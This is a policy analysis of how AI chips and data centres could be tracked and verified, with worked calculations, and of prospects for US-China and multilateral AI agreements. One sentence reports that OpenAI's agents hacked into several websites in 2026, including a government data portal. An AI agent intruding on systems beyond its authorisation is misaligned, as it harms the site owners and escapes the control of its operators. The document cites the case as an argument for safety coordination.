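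Spreading data centres across countries protects them better in wartime than spreading them within one country. AWS had spread its Bahrain region over several zones and still lost it. An agreement could require states to keep copies of essential records in a second country, as Estonia does voluntarily. The cost would be modest, whereas dispersing the largest AI clusters would be much more expensive.

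As Brookings notes, no agreement with a host state can guarantee that a third country won't attack. States could promise one another to spare civilian data centres, but Iran's stated reason for striking Bahrain shows how such a promise might fail. The same data centre can serve both a bank and an army, so an attacker can claim that its target was military.

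## Can outsiders know where the chips are and on what terms they are used?

A data centre's exterior doesn't show whether it serves a bank or an army. Governments struggle even with simpler questions, and Malaysia had to ask Washington who was importing chips into Malaysia. A state affected by other countries' decisions about compute needs to know the terms on which they supply chips and to be able to check that buyers keep to those terms. Without both, it can't tell whether a treaty, a licence condition or a siting rule is working.

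### Who can read the terms

Outsiders can read and criticise an export rule once BIS publishes it, but BIS does not have to consult anyone before issuing it. When BIS released the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Poland could see that the rule placed it in the middle tier, and Nvidia argued publicly that the rule "would do nothing to enhance US security" (Fortune, 2025). BIS dropped the rule four months later.

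Outsiders also can't see individual transactions, even when the rule governing them is public. Exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically, but only US agencies can see these filings, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Malaysia could therefore read the rule that put it on the licence list without learning who the buyers were.

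Outsiders learn much less from negotiated licences. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS was still "engaging" with the two Gulf companies about their security requirements when it announced the approvals. Other governments could not know what to offer for the same deal or judge the safeguards against leaks. Secrecy also helps Washington bargain, because buyers cannot compare terms.

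Outsiders can usually learn the least about private contracts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying data centres says that AI developers' agreements to rent particular sites are often secret. Investors may have to disclose a large shareholding, but the Gulf funds' stakes in Anthropic were below the 5 per cent threshold for disclosure.

No treaty has yet created a register of chips. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, governments would share their chip inventories with international inspectors, but the United States and China would control the council that acts on the findings. Other member states might therefore learn a great deal but be unable to change anything. In the table, Malaysia is the affected state.

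| Arrangement | What Malaysia could learn | What it could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Published US rule | The thresholds and the countries listed, but not who holds licences | It can send comments, which BIS may ignore |
| Another state's negotiated licence | That the licence exists and perhaps the number of chips | Nothing formally |
| Private investment contract | Whatever the companies announce or must tell investors | Only matters under Malaysian law, such as a building permit |
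| Treaty register | Declared sites and chips, if ordinary members may see them | Suspected breaches, subject to the treaty's voting rules |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of sites with their chip counts would help thieves and, as the attacks on Amazon's Gulf sites suggest, enemy planners. But BIS could publish its standard licence conditions and the total computing power it has approved for each country without naming a customer or a building.

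### How ready the methods are

Knowing the terms is of little use if nobody can check compliance. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing chips through hardware as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that could start within about a year, rating each on how reliably it would catch violators and how much access it needs. Both sets of ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has tested most of the newer methods against a determined opponent.

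| Method | What it can show | What the chip holder reveals | Readiness (Ansari) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment records | Who bought chips and where they went | Customers and quantities | Deployable now | Low |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | A full inventory | Near-term | Not rated separately |
| Satellite and power data | That a large site exists, and its rough size | Electricity use | Deployable now for rough detection | Not rated |
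| Inspectors on site | Which chips are in the building | Access to the premises | Deployable now | High |
| Location checks in chips | Roughly where a working chip is | Approximate location | Near-term | High |
| Hardware that meters use | How much computing a chip has done | A record of activity | Needs research | Not rated |

### Sales records and registries

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use this work in *How to Catch a GPU* to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Investigators may still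 not know where a chip is, even if they know who owns it.

An auditor can trace particular chips by taking a random sample and comparing invoices, transport documents and warehouse receipts. This works best when the manufacturer sells directly to the user, but many chips pass through distributors to small resellers in several countries, where an American auditor may have no right to inspect the resellers' records. Documents can also be forged, so Avellar and Grunewald would use them mainly to check that American companies do not sell directly to prohibited customers.

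A registry would give each chip a unique ID at the factory and record every transfer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips and partly because several small sites can train a model together. The registry would be weakest at tracking chips that companies sold before it began.

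Officials could test a registry by asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving an owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to the nearest US embassy or trade office, which is too little time to retrieve it from another country. They rate this as highly effective. It would not disrupt data centres much, because operators already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips, they replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, which would be 450 chips a year in a cluster of 100,000.

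A complete registry would give whoever held it a map of a country's computing power. Ansari cites a warning from Sastry and colleagues that oppressive governments could misuse such a registry.

Employees may know about smuggling that the records conceal. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would pay people who report smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a $252 million penalty, the size of the one Applied Materials paid, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. The bill still needed a vote in the House.

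### Satellites and electricity

Epoch AI finds large AI data centres by searching satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, then checking building and air-quality permits. It estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79 per cent.

Estimates based on cooling equipment can be very accurate, but they can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, measured their fans and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in the permit. In Wisconsin, it mistook Microsoft's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

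Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites are good at detecting data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size has cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips, or even 100,000.

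Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but not the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The sites that satellites reliably find are about 600 times larger than that limit.

Electricity records can narrow the search. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand, so high, steady consumption alone doesn't prove that a site contains AI chips. But the list of candidate sites would be short enough for inspectors to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. Outsiders would need the utility's help to get the records, but Scher and colleagues consider them less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share.

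### Estimating chips from a power bill

Suppose a utility's records show that a site draws 105 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. At 70 per cent, the site's capacity is:

105 ÷ 0.70 = 150 megawatts

Some of that power runs the cooling and other building equipment. Epoch AI normally divides by 1.4 to remove it, or by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies:

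150 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 107 megawatts for the computers

If the site uses the chips in Nvidia's standard 72-chip rack, each has a rated power of 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to include memory, networking and the rest of the computer system:

1,200 × 1.74 ≈ 2,090 watts per chip

107,000,000 ÷ 2,090 ≈ 51,000 chips

If the site uses 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity, and needs 20 to 50 per cent more power than its computers alone, the answer could be anything from 42,000 to 70,000. Real investigations are similarly uncertain. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

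The type of chip matters even more for estimating the site's computing power. 150 megawatts would support about 178,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2, but only about 71,000 at the efficiency of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. An analyst also can't tell from the power bill who rents the chips or what they are calculating.

### Inspectors

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers with export records and check that the machines work. Governments could start these inspections immediately, and they are the most reliable way to find out what a known site contains. They are also one of the most intrusive methods, because inspectors might see trade secrets or military work.

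Inspections can still fail. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that the alleged smugglers used dummy servers and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors, on arrival, check the company's representatives against the credentials it submitted in advance, and test whether the equipment runs. Inspectors also need other sources of information, because a visit to a declared site cannot reveal an undeclared one. Early IAEA inspections missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme for this reason.

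BIS has too few people to inspect every site. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar and Grunewald do not expect to be enough. They propose using accredited private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. Inspecting sites by live video would be cheaper than travelling to them, but they rate it only moderately effective because AI can now generate convincing fake video.

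### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help prove its own location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. The server measures how long the answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it can be at most this far away:

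300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. The chip could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A secret key built into the chip shows that the reply came from the right chip.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry this size. The holder has to reveal only an approximate location. But the check works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot track chips in transit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University researchers that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at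 best. The method also cannot identify a remote user, and a well-resourced opponent might be able to falsify the result.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects operating data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The two newest chip generations can also prove their identity cryptographically through the tool, but the older generation that includes the H100 and H200 cannot. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to companies that refuse. It says the tool covers a growing number of chips, currently more than 100,000.

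Congress may soon make tracking a legal duty through the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The bill would also require chip companies to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

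The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later weakens the association's objection.

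The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but it had become much more likely to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to pass that bill, which they had done every year for half a century.

### Hardware that reports or limits use

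Location checks would not enforce the November 2026 rule's limit on how much computing power a Chinese company may rent abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how compute is accumulated and used over time. For now, the best evidence is in cloud companies' allocation logs and bills. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing these records and rate such audits as moderately effective. The audits would expose customer information, and providers would have to share data to catch a customer that used several of them.

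What an auditor looks for depends on the rule. A company that rented 500 H100s would be using about 7.9 million TPP, well below the American limit of 12 million. If it ran them for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at half their theoretical speed, it would perform:

500 × 4.95 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

If all of this went into training one model, it would be nearly twice the maximum in Scher and colleagues' treaty. An inspector enforcing the treaty would therefore need to know what the chips had been used for as well as how many the company had rented.

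Chips could in principle record this themselves. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed for finding faults and are easy to tamper with. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, with up to 40,000 transistors apiece. Together they would take up only:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors

Each circuit would enforce a licence much like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, stopping the chip when its allowance ran out. Another design puts a second processor in a sealed case to monitor the AI chip and erase its secret keys if anyone opens the case. Ansari classifies both as needing research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If companies started in January 2027, the system would be in wide use between mid-2032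 and the start of 2035.

Inspectors might also check a training run without seeing all of it. The developer would save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would repeat selected stretches of the training to see whether each led from one copy to the next. This would require a computer that both sides trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Existing chips can produce signed proof of what they ran without revealing the data, but Ansari notes that this doesn't yet work across the thousands of chips in a large training run.

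A cruder option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links to anything outside it. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model across groups. This would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see code. Training methods that need less communication between chips could make it less effective.

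### Would American tracking build a treaty's tools?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls could be used to test the methods an international agreement would later need. This is convincing for counting and locating chips. The United States could find out how often location checks fail, train auditors and correct its records before a treaty depended on them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. That search is the hardest task, and tracking chips from the factory now would leave fewer to find.

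The Chip Security Act covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not track the large share of the world's AI compute that is in the United States. A treaty that bound both the United States and China would have to cover those chips too.

The Act would also do little to develop metering, because it calls for techniques that are already feasible when it becomes law. It directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, but Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. Even a perfect record of where chips are could not show whether someone had used them for a prohibited training run.

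A system that catches commercial smugglers may not be good enough against a government, and Scher and Thiergart assume that the violators of a treaty would be well-resourced states. Ansari thinks that even a state with advanced laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, but it might compromise them during manufacture. He therefore recommends hardware that leaves evidence of tampering rather than hardware meant to prevent it.

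Trust is a further obstacle. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to an American company, and American officials audit the results. China would have little reason to accept that company's word about Chinese data centres, and the United States would distrust a system run by Huawei just as much. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which considers the interests of developing countries, argues that checks built into chips would probably need a multilateral institution like the IAEA. Open designs, servers run by several governments and shared control of the keys would make the American tools easier to adapt for a treaty. If the United States builds the tools only for its own enforcement, other states will probably have to replace the parts that matter most for trust.

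## Would the leading states agree to shared rules?

Even the best tracking tools would be of little use if the United States and China refused to join a treaty. The United States has jurisdiction over most advanced AI chips, and China is the only other country whose developers come close to the best American models. Sceptics say a country in the lead has no reason to share control. Advocates of shared rules reply that the leader could lose its position, and that some dangers of AI would affect it even if it stayed ahead.

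### The leader's reasons

Donald Trump made the sceptics' argument in September 2026, after three days of talks with Xi Jinping in Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at one to two years and said he was "not looking to open it up." On this view, the United States would lose more than China from a limit that applied equally to both, because it would give up a growing advantage and China would give up only the hope of catching up.

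Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, also doubts that international rules can bind the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that the US government treats sovereignty over its own AI development as strategically essential.

Trump's estimate is well above most others from 2026, which put China three to nine months behind. A lead that short could disappear, and a country that expects to lose its lead can get better terms by negotiating early, as the United States did with Intelsat. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, argues that guardrails would be in the interest of both the United States and China, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

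The advocates also argue that a lead doesn't protect a country from accidents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The leading country may be more likely to cause such an accident, because its agents are more capable.

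A sceptic can accept all of this and still conclude that the two governments need a hotline more than a treaty. The risk of misunderstanding is a good reason to talk, but a much weaker reason to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

### When breaking an agreement pays

A state that signs an agreement may still decide to break it. Suppose a government has accepted a limit on training runs and is considering a secret run above the limit. Its gains and losses can all be measured in months of lead over its rival:

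- *G* is what it gains if nobody finds out.
- *p* is the chance that the others catch it before it gains anything.
- *L* is what it then loses, because they cut off its chips and abandon the agreement.

If keeping the agreement counts as zero, the average result of breaking it is:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

Nobody knows the true values, so take a gain of 6 months, a loss of 10 months and a 30 per cent chance of detection:

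0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = +1.2 months

A state would gain slightly by breaking the agreement. It would no longer gain if the chance of detection rose above *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), which here is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Gain | Chance of detection | Loss | Average result of breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 30% | 10 | +1.2 |
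| Better inspection | 6 | 50% | 10 | −2.0 |
| Heavier penalty | 6 | 30% | 20 | −1.8 |
| Less to gain from one secret run | 3 | 30% | 10 | −0.9 |
| The run also carries a 2% risk of a disaster costing 100 | 6 | 30% | 10 | −0.8 |
| A leader that others can hardly punish | 6 | 30% | 2 | +3.6 |

The disaster row quantifies the advocates' argument about shared risk. A small chance of a very large loss is enough to make compliance the better choice for a government, provided it believes the risk is real.

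The last row shows the sceptics' case, in which other states can do little to punish the leader and inspectors would need a 75 per cent chance of catching it breaking the rules. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has this weakness because the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

The example also assumes that the rival is keeping its promises. A state caught cheating mainly loses the agreement itself, which is worth little if the rival is already breaking it. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a state that put the odds of Chinese or American cheating above 40 per cent would value the agreement at less than 6 months, and would again gain by breaking it. Better inspection therefore both deters a government from cheating and reassures it that others are not cheating.

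Whether a government would keep to shared rules depends on how decisive it thinks AI will be. If it believed that one secret training run would win it a lead of 100 months, inspectors would need a 91 per cent chance of catching the run to deter it. Tougher penalties and better inspection can do a lot to deter cheating when the prize is a few months' lead, but much less when leaders believe the winner takes everything.

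### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their May meeting in Beijing led to a Board of Trade. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September meetings together produced agreements on tariffs and on better communication about AI risks.

The clearest result on AI came in September, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. They set the next round for 27 November, but neither government appears to have published results from it.

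A hotline is useful only if both sides know when to use it. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an "incident", which might mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the calls on each side. These questions were still open when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, which is weaker than the September announcement.

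Bessent later said that the two presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

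The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, yet CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks or China's official account. Trump did suggest to Fox News that week that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He has also put off tougher limits, according to US media reports cited by CNA. He told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

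The United States still decides on its chip controls alone, and nothing the US and Chinese governments announced in 2026 limits how much computing power either may build or lets either inspect the other's data centres. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

The United States and China have shown that they can restrain themselves when each can hurt the other. Under their trade truce, the United States suspended its 2025 extension of export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended the rare-earth controls it had imposed in response. Each faced a large and nearly certain loss, and neither needed inspectors to see whether the other's restrictions were in force. A limit on secret training runs would be much harder to trade in this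 way.

The truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi plan to meet again before then, at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. China wants the United States to relax its restrictions on chips and AI, and the United States wants faster licences for rare earths, according to Standart's *Преди срещата на Г-20! Кой отива при Тръмп*, a Bulgarian commentary. The summit is an unlikely place to found an international institution. Sega's *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20* reports that the United States excluded South Africa and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and other international organisations. The United States did invite Finland and Norway, which lead the campaign for an AI agency with verification powers.

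### The UN framework and the Paris Call

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has set the most ambitious timetable. Arab News reports that at the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists six elements of the framework, none of which concerns chips or data centres: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice.

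Guterres wants national rules to be compatible rather than identical, which should make it easier for governments to join. But Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It cites an article in which Renata Dwan and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, point out that neither country supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

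The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has signatories already. French President Emmanuel Macron launched it on 9 November at a meeting of about 50 participants. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of its commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and publish results that are not sensitive.
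- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including loss of control over an AI system.
- Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and build in ways to interrupt them.
- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

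Six governments signed on the day, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among those six. Bessent also attended, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

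OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, so it covers some of the most important American developers even without their government's agreement. The Next Web reports that Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. Voluntary promises from some companies are worth having, but rivals that promised nothing could put pressure on those companies to abandon them. The US government also prefers voluntary arrangements. The Brussels Times reports that Trump had American technology executives sign an agreement in September that relied mainly on self-regulation.

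### What middle powers could do without either leader

Researchers use "middle powers" to mean countries that carry weight in the world economy or its institutions but have no developer at the frontier of AI. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), their dependence became obvious in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users less than two weeks after the company had extended access to its most advanced model to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US government later lifted the restriction, but the affected governments had no part in either decision.

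Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy think the best strategy depends on how fast AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has strong reason to ration access, and other countries need something it can't easily do without. The Netherlands already has ASML's machines, and South Korea has memory chips. The three researchers consider such leverage valuable in almost every future they examine.

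Middle powers could also set conditions on access to their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a coalition of middle powers that would let AI companies sell in its members' markets only after safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU as possible members. Macron has likewise argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call.

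There is disagreement about whether this would make models safer. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply more paperwork where the law requires it. Others respond that the EU's code of practice covers the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is convincing only for rules that require changes to the model, because disclosure rules would leave users elsewhere no better protected.

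A much more expensive option is to build rival models. Leicht proposes that allied democracies do this together for about $500 billion over four years, according to an interview published by Tom Reed. That is about fourteen times what Colossus 2 had cost by June 2026. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a joint effort as feasible and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count can include researchers who have moved to American companies. The coalition would also have to buy most of its chips from American designers, under American licences.

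A Forethought article suggests nearly the opposite course for countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom. It advises them to bargain with the United States, which needs their help to stay ahead, because it is unclear whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first. This might give them a share in the technology, but helping one side win the race makes limits on both sides less likely.

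Middle powers have begun to propose an institution of their own. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of ability. Stubb would prefer one like the IAEA but would accept one outside the UN if that helped keep countries such as the United States involved.

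### The case against relying on them

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the September call creates no agency and doesn't specify what level of ability would trigger a meeting. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France did not sign it. Neither did Japan and South Korea, which have some of the best bargaining positions in the chip supply chain. Of the six governments that first signed the Paris Call, all but France had signed the September call, so the two initiatives began with largely the same supporters.

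In GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?*, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis says middle powers don't necessarily share the same views and haven't found a way to combine their strengths. They also lack the coercive power of the United States and China. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center thinks they do best on narrow issues that don't require them to confront either country. Shared testing and incident reports fit that description better than a limit on American training runs would.

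Their own laws are a further weakness. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI covering risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding. Outside the EU, no rule required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost all the evaluation bodies lacked the power to act on what they found. These governments could fix many of the gaps without waiting for the United States or China.

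The US and China can also split a coalition. The US State Department has warned that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in competing initiatives, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's AI organisation, and its president signed the September call. If Washington enforced its warning, Kazakhstan would have to choose between the two groups, and a planned investment of up to $10 billion involving Nvidia would be at risk.

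Middle powers can still prepare an agreement, even though they cannot impose one. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) identifies an opening in 2027, when the United Kingdom chairs the G20 and plans to put AI at the centre of its agenda. An AI summit is also due in Geneva that June. Middle powers could develop common tests and reporting formats, which would then be ready if Washington and Beijing later wanted them.

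### What could change the calculation

Commentators most often mention a severe incident as the event that could bring states to agree. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where there are existing institutions to build on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly expects fatal mistakes with military AI to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But a crisis could make agreement harder if each government blamed the other, which is why the details of the hotline matter.

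Trump's reason for refusing, that the United States is ahead, would no longer hold if Chinese models caught up. The United States would then have less to protect and more to gain from limits on its rival. But China might by then expect to take the lead and refuse for the same reason. The best time for a bargain may be when both governments are unsure who will win, which is unlikely for now because Trump is confident that the United States will. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this confidence makes Trump more willing to talk about safety, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

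Advocates of a treaty would gain most from reliable verification. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement so that the United States and China could each check the other without having to trust an international body. In the numerical example, raising the chance of detection from 30 to 50 per cent was enough to make compliance the better choice for an ordinary member. Better detection would not be enough for a leader that nobody could punish. The leader would also have to fear losing something, as the United States feared losing its supply of rare earths.
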